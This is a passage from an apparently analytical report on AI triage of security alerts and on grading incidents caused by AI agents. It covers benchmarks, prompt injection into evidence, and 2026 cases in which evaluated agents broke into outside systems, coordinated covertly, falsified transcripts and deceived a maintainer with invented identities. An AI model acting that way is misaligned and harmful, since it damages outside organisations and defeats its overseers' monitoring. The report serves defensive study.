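| All | 97.1% of 475 | 73.4% of 319 |

The agent recognised 461 real incidents and missed 14. It rejected 234 false alarms and wrongly kept 85. The rejection rates by type imply only about 219 rejections, and Begimher and colleagues don't explain the difference. They say experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from operational data, and no analyst worked through the benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent does better than people on the same cases.

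About 60% of the cases were real incidents, a far higher share than most teams would see. In an organisation with 100 alerts a day, one of them real, an agent with the same error rates would leave about 27 for people to read, nearly all of them false alarms. It would also wrongly close a real alert about once a month.

Begimher and colleagues also tested whether the agent had investigated or had only restated the alert, which they call "alert parroting". They counted the facts it found that were not in the alert and that it could learn only by using its tools. The agent found an average of 5.67 such facts per case, and on real incidents it found 41.9% of those the engineers had listed. An agent can evidently reach the right verdict while missing more than half of these facts, which matters for severity because the missing ones may include what the attacker took.

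The depth figures may be unreliable because the overall figure of 41.9% equals that of the best category, while the other three range from 18.0% to 35.7%. An average of all four would be below 41.9%.

### Five ways to investigate an alert

Tsegai and colleagues got much worse results when they gave a model one alert and made it decide what to look for. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores logs for analysts to search. The model can search the surrounding logs but can't see the correct answer. The sample contains 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack.

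The comparison covered five common ways of organising a model's work, all using GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from the published totals.

| Approach | What the model does | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
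| Self-Refine | Decides, then reviews its own decision | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Decides, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens per alert and missed the most.

Empty search results account for many of the errors. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, versus 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. About 82% of these alerts were harmless, the same share as in the whole sample, so an empty search was practically no evidence that an alert was harmless. A search may come back empty because nothing happened, or because the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

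Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the model had found no new record and only reinterpreted what it had already read.

The models also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and with four of the five approaches they had found fewer records when they closed it. They should search harder before closing an alert, because a closed alert may get no further review, whereas an analyst will look at an escalated one again.

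The five approaches often missed different attacks. A team that ran all five and escalated an alert if any of them did would catch 199 of the 225 attacks (88%). It would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts and pay for five investigations per alert.

### The proposed repair

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. It divides an investigation among four components:

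- The Strategist decides what to search for and then commits to a verdict, citing its evidence.
- The Executor runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. It doesn't use a language model.
- The Adversary challenges the verdict using the evidence alone, without access to the Strategist's reasoning.
- The Judge decides, or asks for another round of searches.

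AIDA's Judge needs concrete signs of an attack to escalate an alert. Closing one requires positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a search complete enough to justify it.

In one case, the Strategist classified seven logins to a mailbox within three minutes as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary pointed out that all seven had succeeded and had come from one internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge closed the alert.

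On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that belonged to the attack. Each alert cost about 11 cents to process.

The debate between the components contributes less to the improvement than the design suggests. In the main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation, and never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50. The Strategist alone raised five false alarms rather than one, but used less than a fifth of the tokens. Most of the improvement in catching attacks seems to come from how the Strategist searches and treats empty results, so a team with a small budget might start with those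 methods.

The sample was also easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA, with 5 missed attacks and no false alarms. Nobody would know to write that filter in advance, but it shows that telling attacks from harmless alerts didn't require deep investigation. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording with different attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 and raised two false alarms. This is better evidence that the method generalises, but the sample is small.

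The benchmark does not weight errors by severity. Almost all the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website for weaknesses, and only two came from the intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine. AIDA missed one of those two. That error counts the same as missing one of 126 nearly identical scanning alerts, even though an analyst could learn of the scan from any of the others.

The results also depend heavily on the model. AIDA did as well on the smaller test with one open model of 9 billion parameters as it did with GPT-4.1, but with another of 8 billion it caught fewer than one attack in ten. The error rates of the five original approaches may therefore not apply to newer models, and a team would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

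### Acting on doubtful evidence

The models in ALERT-BENCH could only give a verdict. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let models intervene and found that they did so too readily. In his simulation, an attacker sends a phishing e-mail, uses the stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The defending model can read logs, alerts and e-mails, and can contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. Each episode lasts up to 15 steps, and the attacker keeps advancing unless the model contains the attack.

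Barnes ran 40 episodes with each of four models from late 2025. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, if the model acted | Actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
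| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The third column, which Barnes calls a false positive rate, is the share of episodes with at least one mistake, not the share of actions that were mistaken. The models made a little over four wrong containments for every ten correct ones. Whenever they acted, they identified the real threat, but they often contained something harmless as well.

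He concludes that Sonnet 4.5 is partly calibrated because it waited longest and made mistakes in the fewest episodes. The fourth column makes this less convincing, because once Sonnet decided to act, it was about as likely as the others to hit an innocent target. Its lower overall rate comes largely from the 15 episodes in which it did nothing. Every episode contained a real attack, but the scoring has no penalty for failing to contain it. Sonnet also checked trusted evidence before only 39% of its actions, hardly more than GPT-5.2 did, so waiting longer did not mean it checked the target more carefully.

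Sonnet's 45% comes from only 40 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the scenarios at the difficulty level it used, with 20 in one place and 40 in another. Still, all four models made mistakes often enough to count against letting a model that reviews alerts isolate machines on its own.

Models dismissed too much in ALERT-BENCH and intervened too much in OpenSec, but in both they reached verdicts before they had the evidence to support them. A team could measure this by recording, for each verdict, whether the model had retrieved anything about the machine or account in question.

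### Why "uncertain" can be the better answer

A reviewer that may answer "uncertain" can pass an alert to a person instead of guessing. The value of that option depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss if nobody acts on it, and *c* the cost of a human review. If a human reviewer would catch the problem, the model should close the alert only when

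*p* × *L* < *c*.

Casoria and colleagues estimate that a junior analyst costs about $59 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs about $10. If a missed incident would cost $100,000, the model should close an alert only when the chance that it is real is below 1 in 10,000.

The same calculation applies to AIDA, which closed 1,017 alerts, 7 of which (about 0.7%) belonged to the attack. At $10 a review, closing them all saves money only if a missed attack costs less than about $1,450 on average. That error rate may therefore be acceptable for alerts with a low potential impact, such as a routine scan of a public website, but far too high for others, such as a stolen cloud key. This is a reason to give a reviewing model an impact rating that it can't change.

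A wrong "malicious" verdict usually does less harm than a wrong "benign" one, because an analyst can correct it. It becomes much more harmful if software acts on the verdict automatically, as in OpenSec.

Eilertsen and colleagues also argue that avoiding wrong verdicts matters more than reducing the number of uncertain ones. In their system, a model chooses searches from a short list, summarises the results and answers "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". They tested four inexpensive models on two half-hour periods from a web server's logs, one during an attack and one without. They invented the starting alert, which read only "Suspicious behaviour". Each model reviewed each period 100 times.

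| Model | Attack: malicious / uncertain / benign | No attack: benign / uncertain / malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 6 / 0 | 89 / 10 / 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 15 / 4 | 52 / 48 / 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 2 / 3 | 85 / 14 / 1 |

GPT-5-mini never gave a wrong verdict, but it also never closed a harmless alert, so analysts would still have had to read every one. Claude 3 Haiku would have saved them most of that work, and it never called the attack benign. Gemma called the attack benign four times, which would have let it continue. Counting "uncertain" as an error would hide the difference between those verdicts and GPT-5-mini's "uncertain" ones, which would have taken up analysts' time.

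Without the searches, none of the models ever called the attack malicious. Eilertsen and colleagues write that all the models called it benign, but in their results table three of the four mostly answered "uncertain", which is the right answer when an alert contains so little information. The experiment covers only one attack, so repeating it 100 times shows how consistent a model is but not how well it would do on other attacks.

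In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, experienced analysts chose to use an AI assistant on 108 tickets in their real work. They reused some or all of its draft text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. Of the 40 alerts the assistant marked uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved a connection through the same common tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the assistant had no source for that information.

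Much of the assistant's uncertainty came from missing local knowledge. A team could supply this by giving the assistant past verdicts on the same type of alert, or a list of what is normal on its network. The tickets can't show how accurate the assistant was, because analysts chose which ones to use it on and read its draft before deciding. In all seven cases of outright disagreement, the assistant labeled the alert "malicious" and the analyst labeled it "benign". The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the assistant.

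A model's stated confidence would help to sort alerts if it were well calibrated. The Strategist gave a confidence of 0.95 for a harmless mail program, so a team should compare a model's confidence with the team's own verdicts before using it as a threshold. The team should also check each severity level separately, since a model could be well calibrated on thousands of low-severity alerts and badly wrong on the few high-severity ones.

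Teams may be tempted to skip these precautions to save money. Casoria and colleagues found that using language models in a SOC loses money in most configurations, and that profit depends mainly on how much the model may do without supervision, provided it is accurate. In their calculation, they assumed that people notice and redo every wrong answer. That assumption is least likely to hold in the most profitable configurations, because nobody would be checking a fully autonomous model's answers.

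### Hostile text in the evidence

An attacker can often write part of what a reviewing model reads, such as a web address in a log or a comment in a ticket. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, measured how often such text changes the severity a model assigns. They gave four models the same cases with and without hostile text. They counted only the cases in which a correct severity label became wrong, to exclude errors the models would have made anyway.

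| Defence | Cases in which a correct label became wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8–25.0% |
| Removing suspicious text | 28.1–34.4% |
| Fixed rules for the final label | 4.7–9.4% |
| StateFence (fixed rules and facts linked to their sources) | 1.6–6.3% |

Each range covers the four models, with 64 cases per model. Without a defence, the attacker changed a correct label in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. If a team sorts its queue by severity, an attacker may only need to lower an alert's label, because analysts may then never reach the alert.

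Removing suspicious text worsened the results for every model. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares suggest that the filter also deleted context the model needed and didn't constrain the label. Evidence of an attack often looks suspicious, so a filter that removes everything suspicious will often remove evidence too.

The paper's own defence, StateFence, works mainly on the label. It first converts the evidence into short facts, each linked to its source. After the model answers, fixed rules check its label against the evidence. The label must be Critical if there are signs that someone has abused a privileged account or an access token, and High if a valuable machine appears compromised. Otherwise the model's label stands.

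The researchers wrote these rules by hand for known scenarios, so the rules don't protect against an attack that matches none of them. The rules can also cause errors. An authorised test of a privileged account could force a Critical label, and the rule for valuable machines lowers a model's Critical label to High. StateFence did better than three existing filters on evidence from public sources, where hostile text spoiled 4.7% of its labels, compared with 12.5–17.2% for the filters. The check against attackers who know the rules included only four severity cases, too few to show how well the defence would resist such attackers.

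Some of the models were also unreliable without interference. In about 31% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast each gave a wrong label both when the evidence was clean and when it was hostile. An organisation would need to fix these errors before it would be worth protecting its severity labels from interference.

### From ordinary alerts to alerts about agents

None of these tests used alerts about AI agents. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents' own runs, but its system uses no language model to judge them. The system applies fixed rules to recorded events to work out what an agent did, so anyone with the same records and rules can reproduce the result.

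AgentTriage uses a small adapter for each type of agent software to translate events into a common format. It then matches each tool request to its result by their shared identifier, not their timing. It traces where the request came from and compares the action with a policy written before the run. Every claim in the diagnosis must cite a recorded event. If a necessary event is missing, the system reports that it can't reach a diagnosis.

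In the AgentTriage example, an agent is asked to write to a protected file. The tool request shows only an attempt, and the agent's closing message can't prove that the write happened, so AgentTriage reports a completed write only if it finds the matching result. It distinguishes between attempted, blocked and executed attacks, which the default severities in GuardDuty and Defender largely don't reflect.

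Ying and colleagues recorded 159 runs on five kinds of agent software and had 120 cases judged independently. AgentTriage got everything right in 85.8% of those cases, including the action, its arguments, the outcome and the supporting evidence, compared with 68.3% for the best alternative using the same records. About 3.6% of AgentTriage's claims lacked support.

The diagnosis can include only what the adapter recorded. The malicious skill that Datadog analysed stole a token before the skill's text reached the model, so an adapter that recorded only the model's tool calls would have missed the theft. AgentTriage also does not grade severity. In the invented coding session, it could establish that the command posting the cloud key had run and that the policy forbade it, but an analyst would still have to find out what the key gave access to.

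The error rates measured on ordinary alerts probably don't apply to alerts about agents. Because an agent usually has valid access, the reviewer has to compare its actions with the user's request and the company's rules, and ALERT-BENCH and SIR-Bench test neither comparison. The closest match in SIR-Bench may be malicious file execution, since coding agents also do much of their work inside a machine, where CloudTrail doesn't record it. In that category, the reviewing agent rejected fewer than half of the false alarms.

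The models' failure modes are more likely to carry over. Agent telemetry has gaps, so searches will often come back empty. It also contains the web pages, e-mails and documents the agent read, so a reviewing model will encounter text written by outsiders in ordinary sessions as well as in attacks. A team could reduce both risks by using fixed rules to establish which actions were completed, as AgentTriage does, and asking a language model only whether those actions fit the user's request. The model would still have to read the request and some of the surrounding text, so its answer should not be able to lower a severity the rules have set.

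## The 2026 agent intrusions and how their seriousness was recognised

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing broke into outsiders' systems, or tried to, in four sets of incidents. OpenAI ran the agents in two, Anthropic in one, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in one. Their accounts show when the harm began, who noticed it, and how seriously staff took the first signs.

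### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

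The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal held only aggregated statistics.

No alert appears to have drawn anyone's attention to the break-in at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the team e-mailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the e-mail arrived. According to Cyprus Mail's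 *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

OpenAI's e-mail described a "security vulnerability", and the passages Information Age quotes contain no severity grade. Services Australia first checked whether the vulnerability was real, as a team would with any outsider's bug report. But OpenAI also wrote that a model had already used the flaw, so this was also an incident report. After an incident, someone has to fix the flaw, preserve the logs and find out what else the intruder touched. A low internal grade would explain why OpenAI took at least 29 days to send the e-mail, but that is a guess.

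### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages through an internal software server, and some had disallowed internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
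| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a sweep of network ports, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | After the software server failed, an alert led responders to find that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed evaluations on 7 July |
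| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related activity | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI gives no severity grade for any of these alerts. The responders on 27 June found the agents' improvised message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or why it mattered.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's forensic timeline. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,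 companies say*.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

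The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Any grade it was given could not have reflected the harm to Hugging Face, because nobody yet knew of a connection. The alert was still urgent, because agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI kept credentials in the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the evaluation.

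OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

An outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so OpenAI's own account is the only source for the history of the alerts.

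### Three breaches in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The exercises required the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

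- In four runs, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, a model published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, to get further into that company's infrastructure.
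- In another run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest breach dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs, and the first two organisations it reached had not detected anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal did not lead anyone to the evaluation. Anthropic assigns no severity levels, although it says the database breach had the most serious impact.

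Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, rarer than the one bad session in 10,000 assumed in the base-rate example. A live monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs alongside the six. Anthropic had an easier task in its retrospective search because it was looking specifically for internet access where there should have been none.

### AISI's evaluation

AISI was the quickest of the three to recognise a problem. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity, and they found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident and, within an hour of the alert, had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

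The activity had begun on 25 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

The alert revealed little of this. Outgoing Tor traffic has many possible causes, and an analyst could not have guessed from it that an agent was deceiving a volunteer programmer. AISI's post doesn't include the alert's grade. The institute later assessed each action for its potential to cause harm and says it is treating the matter as "a serious incident", but its post doesn't include a rating on a severity scale.

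AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its account. The account was public by 5 August, when Willison (2026) linked to it.

| Case | From the event to recognition by the agents' operator | From recognition to telling those affected | Alert before recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | None reported |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | Yes, but none about Hugging Face |
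| Anthropic's evaluations | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days, longer for one organisation | None |
| AISI's evaluation | Up to 3 days | Not dated | Yes |

### Whether "only a test" lowered the grade

The advice of 27 June is the best evidence that people took an alert less seriously because it came from a test. A port sweep is normal behaviour in an evaluation of hacking skills, so tracing it to one may have reassured the responders. But OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, and knowing that the activity came from a test did not prevent stronger responses later. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the evaluation before they knew that outsiders had been harmed. AISI's staff also knew they were looking at a test, with permitted internet access, and shut it down within the hour.

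Whether a run was a test had a more consistent effect on how closely anyone watched it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research runs. Anthropic acknowledges that an exercise containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Because these organisations thought their tests were safe, they watched them less closely and had fewer findings to grade.

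Uber's category for authorised security testing would be misleading for these intrusions. People had authorised the exercises, but not the attacks on Hugging Face or a stranger's database. An exemption limited to named machines would not have covered either target.

OpenAI now pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts, and it expects the teams involved to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the evaluation after the alert of 27 June, provided that OpenAI had graded the alert severe enough for a page. The company is also developing severity levels for signs of misbehaviour, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, with a set response for each level.

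### Outcome and apparent aim

After the Hugging Face attack, several people emphasised that the agents had not intended harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If severity depends on malice, as it partly did in Microsoft's 2024 definition for Defender, these intrusions would get low grades.

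The table compares the agents' apparent aims with the harm they did. The "plausible worse outcome" column is a judgement based on the published facts.

| Case | Known harm | Plausible worse outcome | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Agent read non-public files | Changed or deleted statistics | Answer a research question |
| Hugging Face | Agents took credentials, private code and data | Tampering with software that others rely on | Pass an evaluation |
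| Anthropic, database | Agent took credentials and accessed several hundred rows | Theft or alteration of more company data | Complete an exercise |
| Anthropic, package | Code ran on 15 systems, one company's credentials stolen | Spread to many more systems | Complete an exercise |
| AISI | None found | Malicious code in publicly used software | Complete an exercise |

The agents' aims don't help rank the cases by severity, because each agent was trying to finish the task it had been given, whether it reached published statistics or a company's production credentials.

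An agent's aim is also difficult to establish. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to find the evaluation's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning before reaching that view, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified entries. Hugging Face had none of this evidence when it had to decide how to respond, and it needed to replace its credentials whatever the agents' aim.

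Grading by actual outcome alone has a different weakness: it would put AISI's case at the bottom because a maintainer read the proposed code carefully and refused it. AISI says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow. A severity grade should therefore also reflect what would probably have happened if one person had been less careful. The online incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has to distinguish incidents from hazards for a similar reason. Its entry on Anthropic's breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), bases the label on the resulting unauthorised access, not on what the models believed.

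An agent's beliefs still help in deciding how urgently to act and what to repair. Anthropic's three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. An agent that continues after recognising a real target needs stopping sooner than one that is about to stop by itself. Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. If so, the remedy is mostly better test environments, but the company whose database Claude entered suffered the same harm either way.

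AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed to its case. According to Out-Law, one was that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. That omission is worth correcting, but it isn't a reason to lower the severity grade. A team could record the agents' apparent aim in a separate field, with a confidence level, and leave it out of the severity calculation.

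### Many small events as one incident

The organisations grouped events in different ways. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It treated them as one intrusion. Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents because four of the runs had hit the same company. AISI says the 19 actions it reported fell into a few connected behaviours rather than being separate incidents, and that most were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5.

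Grouping alerts by session identifier works for the invented coding session, but it would have split the Hugging Face attack into hundreds of pieces. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Another only read four result files that the attackers had already uploaded to a public page, and didn't touch a production machine. Neither session looks like a major intrusion by itself, but both were part of an operation that reached Hugging Face's production systems.

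The two companies eventually connected their investigations because the sessions shared the stolen credentials, the name of an OpenAI server, and an account on an outside storage service. A monitor could search for such links automatically. Products that join findings by user or by session would also need to join them by shared files, destinations and secrets to catch cooperating agents.

Once events are joined into a group, the group needs its own grade, based on what the actions achieved together. Adding up the individual grades would make a busy but harmless evaluation look worse than a single theft. Taking the highest individual grade could miss the harm, since each agent in a relay may do only something minor. The individual records should also keep their own grades. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack, and responders needed to know which ones had.

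Findings can also be grouped too broadly. Anthropic's three incidents shared a cause, the open internet connection, but involved different models, methods and victims. The connection is best recorded as one flaw and the breaches as three incidents, so that the work of helping each victim stays open after the flaw is fixed. AISI similarly needs to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions visible, even though Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the activity.

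OpenAI might have stopped the attack if it had connected its early alerts. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the software server to communicate and to move through the network. On 5 July, they found that agents controlled the same server. Together, the findings show agents gaining power over a system they had already misused, which is a stronger reason to keep the evaluations closed than either finding alone. It is impossible to know whether the people who reopened the evaluations on 7 July would have decided differently.

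How incidents are grouped also affects which ones get a thorough investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wants developers to track all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. A developer that logged AISI's case as 19 minor actions might never select it for in-depth investigation.

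## Six findings graded by each method

Grading the same queue with every method shows most clearly how the methods differ. The six findings below are hypothetical, and the grades assume that each description is true, which an analyst opening the queue would not yet know.

| Short name | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ignored injection | A research assistant with read-only tools fetched a web page with a planted instruction and did not follow it |
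| Credential read | A coding agent that was fixing a page layout opened a file with a production database key, which it did not need |
| Records sent | A message from outside asked for customer data, and a customer service agent e-mailed 40,000 customers' records to an address that is not on the approved list |
| Deleted test database | The same coding agent misread an instruction and deleted a test database, which has a backup |
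| Missing logs | An agent that administers production servers has no logs for one hour |
| Security test | An authorised tester sent the customer service agent a planted instruction, and the agent sent customer records to the tester's server |

### How each method grades the queue

Microsoft's table gives a severity to only two of the six findings. The records sent are Critical because an attacker's message led to the theft of other people's data without any employee clicking anything. The security test is also Critical because it demonstrated the same flaw. The ignored injection gets no severity because the planted text had no effect. The table has no rows for the other three findings, which involve no known attacker.

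Other Microsoft rules might cover some of the gaps. Microsoft uses its ordinary definitions to grade disclosures that don't come through the model, such as those from badly configured storage, and the exposed key file could be one of these. The missing logs might be rated Important under the companion table if someone bypassed the logging. Microsoft can classify anything else at its own discretion, but a company that borrowed the table would have to write the missing rows itself.

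AIVSS needs a rating of ten factors for each agent. These ratings apply OWASP's definitions to the four agents in the queue.

| Factor | Research assistant | Coding agent | Customer service agent | Server agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
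| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Each finding also needs a CVSS base score. Three come from OWASP's closest worked examples: 2.1 for the ignored injection, 5.3 for the missing logs, and 8.7 for the credential read, which resembles OWASP's case of an agent that kept administrator credentials from an earlier session. The other three are assumptions: 8.7 each for the records sent and the security test, and 7.1 for the deleted test database. With no mitigation and the default threat multiplier, the score for the records sent is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.50 × 0.97 = 9.3.

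For ClawSentry, the assumed ranges are again 0 to 3 for tool danger, target sensitivity, command danger and injection evidence. Wang and colleagues sort tools into four levels, read-only, limited-write, system-interaction and high-danger, which would fit a range of 0 to 3. All the agents here are trusted and have no earlier risk in the session.

- For the ignored injection, the tool only reads, so the score is 0 despite the strongest injection evidence.
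- The credential read has a target sensitivity of 3, which gives 0.40 × 3 = 1.20.
- The records sent have a tool danger of 2 and injection evidence of 2, because the attacker's message read like an ordinary request. The score is 0.80 × 1.47 = 1.17.
- The security test has the same tool danger but injection evidence of 3, because the tester used a well-known attack phrase. The score is 0.80 × 1.70 = 1.36.
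- The deletion is Critical by a fixed rule, if the gateway recognises the command as highly dangerous.
- The missing logs contain no action to score.

The SSVC tree for agents, from CERT/CC, turns three answers into an action.

| Finding | Exploitation | Agent | Harm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored injection | Public proof of concept | Copilot | Contained | Scheduled |
| Credential read | Public proof of concept | Specialist | Significant | Out-of-cycle |
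| Records sent | Active | Specialist | Significant | Immediate |
| Deleted test database | None | Specialist | Contained | Scheduled |
| Missing logs | None | Prime mover | Significant | Out-of-cycle |
| Security test | Public proof of concept | Specialist | Significant | Out-of-cycle |

Together, the methods give these results.

| Finding | Microsoft | AIVSS | ClawSentry | SSVC tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
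| Ignored injection | No severity | 4.4, Medium | 0, Low | Scheduled |
| Credential read | No row | 9.5, Critical | 1.20, High | Out-of-cycle |
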